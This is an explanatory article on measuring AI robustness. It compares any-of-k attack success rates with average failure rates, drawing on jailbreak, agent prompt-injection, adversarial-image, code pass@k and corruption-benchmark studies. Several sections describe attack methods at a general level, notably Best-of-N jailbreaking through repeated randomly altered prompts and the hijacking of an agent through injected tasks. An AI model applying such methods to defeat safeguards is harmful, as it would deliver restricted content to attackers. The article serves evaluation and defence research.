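# Any-of-k and average failure rates in measuring AI robustness

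## What a robustness score counts

AI robustness is the degree to which a model keeps behaving as its developer intends when its inputs are unusual or hostile. Researchers measure it by trying to make the model fail. With an image classifier, they alter a photograph slightly and see whether the label changes. With a chatbot, they look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to comply with a request it should refuse. With an AI agent (a model that acts for a user through tools such as email or a web browser), they try prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in material the agent will read and seeing whether the agent follows it. Testers then usually publish a percentage, often called the attack success rate (ASR).

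"Robustness score" can refer to at least two different percentages. One is the share of all tries on which the model failed, and the other is the share of the attacker's aims that worked at least once over many tries. Both can be calculated from the same records, and for the same model the first can be 1% and the second 63%.

### Reading a test table

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a jailbreak attempt into three steps. An attacker produces a prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model. One run through these steps is an attempt. The goal is what the attacker wants, such as an answer to a particular harmful request or one hijacked task, and an attacker can make many attempts at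 a single goal. The number of attempts a test allows per goal is its attack budget, written k.

Suppose a tester picks five goals and makes four attempts at each, with these invented results:

| Goal | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | held | held | held | held | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | held | failed | held | held | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | held | held | held | held | 0 of 4 |
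| 4 | failed | failed | failed | failed | 4 of 4 |
| 5 | held | held | held | failed | 1 of 4 |

The model failed on 6 of 20 attempts, so its average failure rate is 30%. It failed at least once on goals 2, 4 and 5, so its any-of-4 rate is three goals in five, or 60%. A tester who stopped after two attempts per goal would have reported 40%, or 20% after one attempt. The 20% and the 30% both estimate the chance of failure on one attempt, but the 20% uses only a quarter of the data. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts the usual measure with the all-of-k rate, the share of goals on which the model fails on every attempt. Here that rate is 20%, from goal 4 alone.

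The any-of-k rate appears in papers as ASR@k, ASR@N or "Top-1 of k". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the phrase "attack success rate" suggests a fraction of attacks. The figures in jailbreak studies are instead fractions of goals. A reader who takes the 60% above to mean that six in ten attacks succeed overestimates the share of successful attacks by a factor of two.

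Some tests have no attacker. The tester draws altered inputs from a perturbation distribution, a stated set of probabilities for, say, camera noise or typing errors, and reports the average failure rate over the draws. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this average-case robustness and notes that a few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate it. The paper contrasts it with worst-case robustness, which is how the model performs on the most damaging input within some limit, such as a maximum change to any pixel. Testers can rarely compute the worst case exactly, since they would have to search every permitted input. An any-of-k rate lies between the two. It equals the average failure rate when k = 1 and the draws are random, and it moves towards the worst case as k grows.

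The threat model determines which inputs the tester permits and how many. Carlini and colleagues describe it as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, which include the attack budget. Chouldechova and colleagues adapt the idea to jailbreaks, specifying a precise criterion for success, a probability distribution over the goals of interest, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The judge only approximates the success criterion, sometimes poorly.

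*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how poorly a scoring rule can identify failures. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, 100 times each with identical wording. A rule that searched the answers for stock refusal phrases found at least one failure on all 50 requests. A second AI model, which scored how specific and convincing the answers were, found at least one on 25. The researchers' own informal reading gave a figure of about 42%. Some of the answers that the phrase rule counted as failures were incoherent text that contained no refusal.

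### From one attempt to many

Take a single goal, and suppose that every attempt at it has the same chance p of making the model fail and that no attempt affects another. The model holds against one attempt with probability 1 − p, and against all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one attempt works is the remainder:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one failure is 1% in one attempt, about 63% in 100 and about 98% in 400. The model is exactly as likely to fail on the four-hundredth attempt as on the first, so the overall chance rises only because the attacker makes more attempts.

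The same arithmetic applies to the judge's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues consider a judge that wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as failures. If those errors are independent, the judge will have marked about 39.5% of goals as broken after 50 attempts per goal, even if the model never failed. An error rate that hardly matters in an average can therefore badly distort an any-of-k rate, so checking a judge on single answers is not enough to show that it is accurate enough for any-of-k scoring.

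The probability p applies to a single goal. A test with many goals has a success probability for each one, and both scores summarise these probabilities. The average failure rate is their mean. For the any-of-k rate, the tester applies the formula to each goal separately and then averages the results. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) compared the per-goal formula with records of repeated jailbreak attempts on models including Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, and found that it described individual goals well. The curve for all goals together follows a power law instead, because some goals are much harder than others.

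Averaging across goals before applying the formula can distort the result. In the invented table, the average failure rate is 30%. Putting that into the formula with k = 4 gives 76%, but the table shows 60%. Using the average assumes that all five goals have the same failure rate, when the model never failed on two of them and failed every time on another.

Independence is also an assumption, and whether it holds depends on the test. Feng and colleagues assume it by treating each attempt as a fresh draw of prompt, answer and judgment. But a model set to always give the same answer to the same prompt will fail on all 100 repetitions or on none, so repeating the prompt adds no information. An adaptive attacker, who changes later attempts based on earlier results, may have a rising chance of success instead of a fixed one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, therefore treats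 near-duplicate prompts, independently sampled variations and adaptive attacks as producing different curves. It treats conversations in which the attacker spreads a request over several turns as measuring a separate quantity. On this view, a curve of success against budget describes the model together with the attack and the judge, so a curve from one test can't be assumed to hold in another.

### Two models with the same average

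Two imaginary models face a long list of harmful requests. Model A fails 1% of the time on every request, while Model B always fails on 1% of the requests and never on the others.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% |
| Any-of-k rate, k = 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Any-of-k rate, k = 100 | about 63% | 1% |
| Any-of-k rate, k = 400 | about 98% | 1% |

With 1,000 requests and 100 attempts at each, each model produces about 1,000 failures in 100,000 attempts. Model A's failures are spread over about 630 requests, while Model B's all come from the same 10. Someone who sees only the failed responses, without the requests that led to them, cannot tell the two models apart.

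The two models need different repairs, though. Model B's developer can find the ten requests it fails on by trying each request once, and can then work on those ten. Model A's failures aren't concentrated in particular requests. A single pass over the 1,000 requests would turn up about ten failures, and a second pass about ten more, mostly on other requests.

Most models will fall between models A and B. A model that fails 10% of the time on a tenth of the requests, and never on the rest, also averages 1%, but its any-of-100 rate is about 10%. If attempts are independent, a model that averages 1% can have an any-of-100 rate anywhere from 1% (model B) to 63% (model A).

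Chouldechova and colleagues found something close to this pair in real models. They put 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 different settings, collecting 49 answers per prompt each time. The settings differed partly in temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The average failure rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings, moving only at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate climbed as temperature rose. While the average held steady, the models became less likely to fail on many prompts, and more of the prompts on which they had practically never failed now had a small chance of failure. Raising the temperature therefore made the models less like model B and more like model A.

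A government test shows the same unevenness between goals. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to hijack an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. They used five injected tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each attack and 80% with 25. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to almost 100%. Some hijacks evidently stayed hard even with repeated attempts, and CAISI's breakdown by task shows success rates well above and well below the average.

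### What "at least one" ranges over

So far, an attempt has mostly meant sending the same prompt again to a model that answers with some randomness. Testers also vary the attack or the model's settings. In each case, they can average the outcomes or count the model as failing if at least one attempt succeeds.

Suppose a tester has two jailbreak methods and two goals, and each method works on a different goal. The average success rate over methods is 50%, and so is the success rate of the single best method over all goals. If the tester joins the methods, counting a goal as lost when either one works, the score is 100%. Carlini and colleagues recommend the joined version for testing a defence. It checks whether any attack in the set succeeds on each example, and only then averages over examples. Their reason also applies to chatbots, since an attacker may pick a different method for each request.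 Some jailbreak papers use "Top-1" for the joined score, and others use it for the score of the best single method.

Joining over settings works the same way. A goal counts as lost if the model fails on it under any of several temperatures or system instructions. This makes sense when the attacker controls the settings, as anyone running an open model on their own computer does, but less sense for a hosted chatbot whose operator has fixed them. Testers can also join over several things at once. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine drew eight answers under each of 49 settings and counted a goal as lost if any of the 392 answers was a failure. If each answer had a 1% chance of being a failure, the goal would still count as lost about 98% of the time.

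Testers nearly always average over goals instead, because almost every model, including both A and B, would fail on at least one goal if the list were long enough. A complete description of a score therefore includes what the tester counted as any-of-k and what the tester averaged over, with the number of each. "ASR@100" alone doesn't show whether the 100 were samples, attacks or settings.

### The same measure in code generation

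Researchers who test programming ability call the same quantity pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took it from Kulal and colleagues (2019) and gave it the form now in general use. They asked Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, to solve 164 short programming problems, and ran each program it wrote against a set of tests. A problem counts as solved at k if at least one of k programs passes. The any-of-k rate applies the same rule to goals, counting a goal if at least one of k attempts makes the model fail.

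The obvious way to measure pass@k is to generate k programs per problem and see whether one works, but the result jumps about from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n, count the c that pass, and ask how often a random selection of k out of the n would include at least one of them:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain no passing program. With n = 200 samples, c = 2 passing programs and k = 100, a selection leaves out the first passing program with probability 100/200 and, given that, the second with probability 99/199. The product is about 25%, so the estimate of pass@100 is about 75%.

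Using c/n = 1% as the success probability in the simple formula gives 63%, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is too low on average. This happens because c/n is a noisy measurement. Suppose the true probability is 1%, so that 63% is the right answer. In 200 samples the tester will sometimes see two successes and sometimes fewer or more, and low counts lower the shortcut's result more than high counts raise it. Over many repetitions the shortcut averages about 55%, while the estimator of Chen and colleagues averages 63%. Their estimator can still be well off on a single problem, as the 75% shows. Test-wide figures are steadier because they average over many problems.

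The estimator needs at least k samples for every problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that n should be reasonably large relative to k and that the samples must be independent draws for the same prompt. It objects to evaluators using n for the number of test cases that one program has to pass. Those test cases all check the same attempt, so together they count as only one sample.

A high pass@k is a good result in code generation. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample and 77.5% within 100, and Chen and colleagues read the rise as a sign of ability that a single sample misses. In a jailbreak test, the same rise would be a sign of weakness, because the one attempt in a hundred that works helps an attacker instead of a programmer. The arithmetic is identical, and Schaeffer and colleagues treat the two cases in parallel.

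In both fields, the benefit also depends on someone recognising the successful attempt. The 77.5% figure applies when tests are available to identify the working program. When Chen and colleagues submitted one program per problem without running the tests, choosing the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability, the figure fell to 44.5%. An attacker who wants working malicious code can test each answer by running it, but one who wants instructions in a subject they do not understand may be unable to tell which one of a hundred answers is correct.

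## The case for counting any success within a budget

The argument for the any-of-k rate is that someone attacking an AI system chooses which inputs to send and usually needs only one to work. The attacker loses little when an attempt fails, can use a program to send the next one, and can share any input that works. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times and answers it once, the average failure rate is 1%, but the attacker has the answer and can ignore the refusals.

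Goodfellow (2018) wrote in *New CleverHans Feature*, a technical report on a software library for testing classifiers, that attackers "will choose the most effective attack, not a random attack". Feng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. They argue that a test with one attempt per goal understates the real risk because attackers can automate thousands of parallel attempts. Such a test can also mislead a developer about which attack matters most. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, they found that one attack had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

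An attack that succeeds against one target can also succeed against others. Carlini and colleagues note that an altered image built to fool one classifier often fools others, even those with different designs and training data.

Their paper gives a reason to care about the worst case even where nobody is attacking. Suppose a system fails once in a billion uses. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish it from a system that never fails. A deliberate search might find the failure. If a capable attacker searches hard and finds nothing, that is strong evidence that the system won't fail by chance either.

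*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) reports that adding heavy, random artificial snowfall to photographs barely affected image classifiers, while lighter snow optimised to mislead them caused confident errors. An average over random snowfall would have made the classifiers look safe.

### Worst-case error in image classifiers

Researchers worked out this way of scoring on image classifiers, years before they applied it to chatbots. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began by writing down a set S of changes that an attacker may make to an image. A typical set allows any change that moves no pixel by more than a small amount. They then defined the quantity that a robust model should keep low:

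ρ(θ) = E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ a permitted change and θ the model's adjustable parameters. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker picks the most damaging change for each image (the maximum), and the tester averages the results over images (the E). If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, ρ is the share of images on which at least one permitted change causes an error. In that case ρ is an any-of-k rate in which the k attempts cover every permitted change.

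Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this kind back to Wald's work in robust optimisation. They valued this one for its guarantee. If ρ is close to zero, almost no image has a permitted change that fools the model, so even an attack that nobody has invented yet will fail on almost every image as long as it stays inside S. A low average error over random changes does not guarantee this.

The maximum is hard to find. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which changes the image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss, while keeping it inside S. For several images they started the search from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as a sign that other attacks of the same type would not do much better. Under their strongest attacks, their best models still labelled 89% of images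 correctly on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs).

An attack that fails to find the worst case can make a weak model look strong. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) say that any practical attack measures a stand-in for the worst case, and warn that developers may improve only the stand-in. They cut the accuracy of several published defences to nearly zero using attacks that did not rely on gradients.

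Even the true worst-case rate, under this definition, is an average over images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) objects that a figure like "90% robust accuracy" gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack, and proposes audits that look for them. Similarly, an any-of-k rate for a chatbot is an average over attackers' goals and gives no information about which goals are easiest to achieve.

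### Combining attacks image by image

No single attack finds every error, so testers began to run several and had to decide how to combine the results. Many papers listed an error rate for each attack, and some reported the highest. Goodfellow argued that even the highest rate could be far too low. He recommended attack bundling, which counts an image as an error if any of the attacks succeeds on it.

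Suppose a tester runs three attacks on ten images, with these invented results:

| Attack | Images the model gets wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 40% |
| C | 1, 5, 8 | 30% |
| Any of the three | 1 to 8 | 80% |

The average error rate over the three attacks is 40%, and the strongest attack reaches 50%. An attacker who can use all three reaches an error rate of 80%, because B adds images 6 and 7 to those that A breaks, and C adds image 8. The combined rate is never lower than the highest single rate, and the two are equal only if the strongest attack breaks every image that the others break.

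Goodfellow gives the extreme case, in which each of 100 attacks breaks a different one of 100 images. Every attack, including the "worst" one, has an error rate of 1%, but the combined error rate is 100%. Goodfellow also treats repeated random starts of a single attack as separate attacks, so the same way of counting covers both different methods and repeated tries.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) turned this into a fixed test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks. Two follow the gradient and set their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 models from published defence papers, and 48 had lower accuracy under attack than the papers had reported.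 The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the original researchers had obtained with 180 restarts of their own attack.

One of the broken defences had a published accuracy of 52.4% under attack. The four attacks left it with accuracies of 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% when run separately, and 18.5% when combined. The average of the four separate results is 43%.

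One attack caused most of that fall, and pooling all four lowered accuracy by only about two more points. In Croce and Hein's main results, the combined accuracy is never more than about 2.2 points below the accuracy under the best single attack, so the attacks mostly break the same images and overlap far more than in the invented table. The larger benefit of combining them is that nobody has to know in advance which one will work. Each of the four did poorly on some model. On its worst model, the most reliable attack fell about 12 points short of the best one, and the other three fell between 59 and 89 points short on theirs.

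The test also supported some earlier claims. For the models from Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under the test was about one percentage point below the published figure on digits and three points below on photographs.

### Attackers who can choose the type of change

A model may resist one type of change and give way to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define two scores for this situation. With n types of change, and with R₁ to Rₙ as the worst-case error rates for each type on its own, the average risk is

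R_avg = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n

The maximum risk, R_max, is the error rate against an attacker who picks the most damaging type of change for each image separately. The maximum and the average both assume the worst change within a type and differ only in how they treat the choice between types. Tramèr and Boneh say the average shows most clearly how robustness to one type trades off against robustness to another, but they prefer the maximum for security.

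Their experiments show how much the choice can matter. The table gives accuracy under attack, which is 100% minus the risk.

| Model | Average over types | Attacker picks the type |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, trained against one type | 44.9% | 16.4% |
| Digits, trained against one type | 47.3% | 0.0% |
| Photographs, trained against both types | 64.1% | 61.1% |
| Digits, trained against both types | 87.6% | 83.8% |

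For the photographs, one type limits the change to each pixel and the other limits the total change across the image. For the digits, the types are small pixel changes and small rotations or shifts. The second model in the table had learned to withstand rotations and shifts and kept 94.6% accuracy against them, but small pixel changes fooled it every time. Its average accuracy is 47.3%, even though an attacker who is free to change pixels would always succeed.

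The gap nearly closes for models trained against both types. Tramèr and Boneh infer that, on most images, these models resist either every type of change or none. An average over attack types is therefore most misleading when a developer has defended against some types and missed others, which is also when the developer most needs a warning.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

A typical image classifier always gives the same answer for the same image. For classifiers with a random component, Croce and Hein took the worst case over the attacker's choices but averaged each attack's results over five runs, so one wrong answer was not enough to count an image as broken. Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, and an attacker who can retry benefits from that randomness too.

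Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, applied large attack budgets to language models. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing chatbots. For each request, they made random surface changes to the prompt, sent it to the model, and had GPT-4o judge the answer. They repeated this until an answer counted as harmful or they reached the limit, which was 10,000 attempts per request for text and 7,200 for images or speech. The attack needs no access to the model's internals, and it doesn't use the results of failed attempts to choose later ones.

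With 10,000 attempts, the attack succeeded on at least half of the requests for all eight text models. The rate was 89% for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models at the time. The attack also worked with images and speech, succeeding 56% of the time on GPT-4o when the request was in an image and about 71% of the time on its voice version.

Many of the attacks succeeded early. Within 100 attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed on 41% of requests and GPT-4o had failed on about 50% (at a cost of $9). When the researchers asked each question once in its plain form, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to only one of the 159 requests (0.6%).

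The gap between 0.6% and 78% reflects both many more attempts and different prompts. Resending the plain request hundreds of times worked much less well than sending altered versions. The 0.6% is also not the average failure rate of the altered prompts, so the two figures do not show what retrying alone achieves. Comparing 41% with 78% shows the effect of retrying more clearly, because only the budget changed.

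The judge's errors would have added up over thousands of attempts, so the researchers filtered out common kinds of false alarm and read every answer it flagged. Their standard for success was fairly low, since an incomplete answer counted if it had some relevant information, although they say most successes were comprehensive. Some remaining errors lowered the measured success rates. When the judge wrongly flagged an answer, the attack on that request stopped, and once a person overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure for the attacker even though thousands of attempts remained unused.

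Hughes and colleagues then fitted a curve to the results:

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

ASR is the any-of-N rate as a fraction, N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. A larger b means extra attempts help the attacker more. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a curve through the two figures (41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000) has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. It gives roughly 62% at 1,000 attempts and would reach 88% at 100,000. On this curve, each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(ASR), so the rate keeps rising, but by smaller steps.

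The researchers tested the curve by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the rate at the full budget. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. They tended to be too low for the models that failed most often, so a developer who relied on them would have underestimated the risk from those models. The curve's shape depends on how success probabilities vary between requests, and the experiment doesn't guarantee that it continues far beyond 10,000 attempts.

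The experiment only partly supports the idea that attackers can share what works. When the researchers resubmitted text prompts that had succeeded once, they got a harmful answer only about 30% of the time, so many of the original successes had involved some luck. Still, a person who receives such a prompt starts from a far better position than the person who had to find it, and may need only a few tries.

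Retries still matter with later models. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says that prompt injection success rates fell over time, but that sophisticated attackers given 10 attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time.

### Limits of a fixed budget

A successful attack proves that the model can fail, but a failed attack proves much less, since a different one might have worked. Any finite number of attempts therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate. The 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet means that at least 78% of the requests were obtainable, and a better attack might succeed on some of the other 22%. Tramèr and Boneh's maximum score had the same limitation. On the digits, their best model kept 83.8% accuracy against an attacker who chose between pixel changes and rotations, but only 62.6% when the attacker could mix the two in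 one image.

Supporters accept the point and try to make the bound as tight as possible. Goodfellow recommends bundling because the combined error rate is always at least as close to the truth as the highest single rate. For some classifiers, a mathematical proof can supply a bound from the other side. One digit classifier in Croce and Hein's study had a proof of at least 93.32% accuracy under any permitted attack. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies between the two, less than one percentage point apart. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but note that the methods of 2019 mostly required a network designed for the purpose, and that each proof covers only the specific images tested.

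The any-of-k rate also becomes less informative at very large budgets. If each independent attempt has a fixed chance of success, however small, the rate approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. With an unlimited budget, a model that fails once in a million attempts gets the same score as one that fails once in ten. Hughes and colleagues say their trends suggest the attack might eventually succeed on any request, though they call for more work to confirm this.

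The usual answer is to fix k at the number of attempts a real attacker could make. At k = 100 the same two models are easy to tell apart, with rates of about 0.01% and over 99.99%. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that any test of a security defence should model an adversary who could plausibly exist. But realism also rules out making the attacker too weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) warns against unrealistic restrictions and holds that a convincing threat model should at least allow the attacker to send queries.

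This answer works, but much of the disagreement is then about the choice of k, which has to depend on the deployment. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) similarly object in *Robic* that image benchmarks set the permitted amount of change arbitrarily, and they prefer to report the amount that halves a model's accuracy. A realistic k can also go out of date quickly. When Hughes and colleagues combined their attack with a second known method, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. A tester who considered 6,000 attempts unrealistic and stopped at 300 would have been reassured by the original attack's results, even though the combined attack reaches 74% within that limit.

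Another complaint is that worst-case scoring gives no credit for partial protection. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) describes a defence that removes many of the harmful changes around every image but leaves at least one. Its worst-case accuracy is 0%, the same as with no defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues against giving credit to a defence that only slows the attacker down, since robustness has not increased if finding a harmful image takes ten seconds instead of one.

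That is hard to dispute for an attacker with a copy of the model and plenty of time. It is less convincing when every attempt costs money or risks detection, and in those cases an any-of-k rate with a modest k does reflect partial protection. If a defence lowers the chance of success on every goal from 1% to 0.01% per attempt, the any-of-100 rate falls from about 63% to about 1%. The difference disappears only at much larger budgets.

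Goodfellow lists several cases in which an attacker can't make many attempts. A service may ban an account that appears to be trying one attack after another, or the attacker may not see the input in advance and have little time to alter it. If the model's answers are random, an input that worked in testing may fail in the real attack. Attackers can get around some of these obstacles. An attacker with a copy of the model can run every attempt in private and send only the best one to the real system, which avoids a ban on repeated attempts. If the answers are random, the attacker can test each input several times and keep the one that works most often. Neither method helps an attacker who has no copy and gets only one try, so an any-of-100 rate overstates the danger from that attacker.

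## The case for the average failure rate

In many uses of AI, nobody is trying to make the model fail. Inputs change because a phone compresses a photograph, rain falls on a car's camera, or a customer mistypes a question, and nobody keeps varying them until the model fails. If ordinary variation like this causes most failures, an operator needs to know how often the model fails on the inputs it receives, and the average failure rate over those inputs measures this directly. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, point to speech recognition, where researchers give more attention to street noise, background chatter and wind than to deliberate attacks.

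An average also converts easily into a number of failures. If a model fails on 0.1% of inputs, an operator who receives a million inputs should expect about 1,000 failures, even if they come in clusters. An any-of-k rate can't be converted this way, because the imaginary models A and B produce the same number of failures but have very different any-of-100 rates.

More testing makes the estimate of an average failure rate more precise without pushing it up. If a model fails 1% of the time on every request, 100 independent attempts typically give an estimate within about one percentage point of the true rate, and 10,000 attempts typically bring it within about 0.1 points. As the number of attempts grows from 100 to 10,000, the model's any-of-k rate rises to nearly 100%.

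Average failure rates can also distinguish models that tie on a worst-case score. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 image classifiers. Three of them, trained by different methods on the same set of small colour photographs, all had 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks from Croce and Hein. Under random noise with the same limit on the change to each pixel, their average failure rates were 2.4%, 1.3% and 0.9%. When the limit was nearly four times larger, the rates were 53%, 32% and 30%. Someone who needed a classifier for a noisy camera that nobody will attack could not use the AutoAttack score to choose among the three.

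### Benchmarks of common corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a standard test of this kind, called ImageNet-C. They took the validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and altered them with 15 types of corruption, grouped into noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type comes in five strengths, for 75 corruptions in all. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a classifier handles changes it hasn't seen.

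The quantity behind the test is

E over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Here c is a corruption, c(x) the altered image, f the classifier and y the correct label. Each corruption's probability is meant to approximate how often it occurs in the world.

The published score adds a correction for difficulty. For each corruption type, the tester adds up the classifier's error rates at the five strengths and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The mean of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error:

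mCE = (1/15) · Σ over types c of [ Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s,c) ]

E(s,c) is the error rate on type c at strength s. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7%. Dividing by AlexNet's error makes scores more comparable across types that differ in difficulty, since fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does.

The result is no longer a failure rate, though. It can exceed 100%, as it did for the small network SqueezeNet (104.4%), and multiplying it by a number of images doesn't give the expected number of errors. The division also gives more weight to corruptions on which AlexNet made fewer errors. Suppose AlexNet gets 80% of noisy images wrong and 40% of darkened ones. If a newer network cuts its error rate on darkened images by ten percentage points, its ratio to AlexNet's error rate falls by 25 points. The same cut on noisy images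 lowers the ratio by only 12.5 points, although it avoids just as many errors. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the mCE alongside the plain average over types and strengths, which is the one to use for counting failures.

A model can also have a low mCE because it is more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compute a second score from the rise in errors between clean and corrupted images. ResNet-50 scored 105% on this measure, slightly worse than AlexNet, although it made far fewer errors overall. They concluded that better accuracy on clean images explained most of the progress from AlexNet to ResNet. An operator can use the total to estimate how many errors to expect, while the rise in errors is more useful to a developer deciding whether to work on robustness to corruption.

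A companion test, ImageNet-P, measures how often a classifier changes its answer between slightly different versions of one image. As an image gradually changed size, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. A result for adversarial logit pairing supports the case for averages particularly well. Other researchers had already bypassed this defence, so its worst-case value was unclear, but a classifier trained with it still changed its answer about 41% less often on a version of ImageNet-P with smaller images.

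Common corruptions also affect more recent models. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose image models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of change. A classifier built on OpenAI's CLIP was right on 68.4% of unaltered ImageNet images. Its accuracy fell to 59.0% under a glass-like blur but only to 67.3% under contrast changes. Its mean accuracy over the nine kinds was about 64%. A classifier built on Meta's DINO v2 fell from 86.6% on unaltered images to a mean of about 85%. Liu and colleagues leave language models to future work. A tester could apply the same method to a chatbot by drawing typing errors or rewordings from a stated distribution and averaging over the answers.

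### How easily noise changes an answer

A benchmark average covers many images, but a tester can also calculate one for a single image. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, define the average-case robustness of a classifier f at an image x as the probability that random noise ε leaves its answer unchanged:

p(x) = P( f(x + ε) = f(x) )

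If the noise stays within the limits set for an attacker, the image counts as adversarially robust only when p(x) equals 1, because any lower value means that some permitted change alters the answer. Han and colleagues compare an image with p(x) = 99% to one with p(x) = 1%. Both fail the adversarial test, but random noise changes the answer 99 times as often on the second. The average failure rate measures how far p(x) falls below 1, so a developer can use it to find the most fragile images in a collection. Han and colleagues did this and also found that standard classifiers were much less stable on some classes of object than on others.

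Measuring p(x) by trial is slow. In their experiments with small networks, the estimate for one image took about 10,000 noisy copies to settle. (A test-wide average needs far fewer copies per image, because errors on individual images partly cancel, and Zhang and colleagues used 100.) Han and colleagues therefore derived formulas that avoid sampling the full image. For a linear classifier with two classes and normally distributed noise, the formula is exact:

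p(x) = Φ(D/σ)

D is the distance from the image to the boundary where the answer changes, σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For other networks, the formulas treat the boundary as flat near the image, so they become less accurate as the noise grows or the boundary becomes more curved.

### Random noise and the worst direction

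The distance D is also the length of the smallest change that alters the answer, so for linear classifiers the average and the worst case both depend on D. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calculates how far apart the two are.

A linear classifier multiplies each of an image's d pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. Its boundary is a flat surface in a space with d dimensions. An attacker who knows the weights can move the image straight towards the boundary, covering only the shortest distance, D. Random noise has no preferred direction, so almost all of its movement runs parallel to the boundary and doesn't affect the classification. If the noise has length L, the part that points towards or away from the boundary is typically about L/√d. For that part to reach D,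 L has to be about √d times D. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784, so the factor is 28.

The exact factor depends on how often the noise has to change the answer. For d = 784, the same geometry gives these approximate figures:

| Length of the random noise | Share of draws that change the answer |
|---|---|
| D | none |
| 5 × D | 1 in 100 million |
| 10 × D | 1 in 400 |
| 12 × D | 1 in 100 |
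| 28 × D | 1 in 6 |

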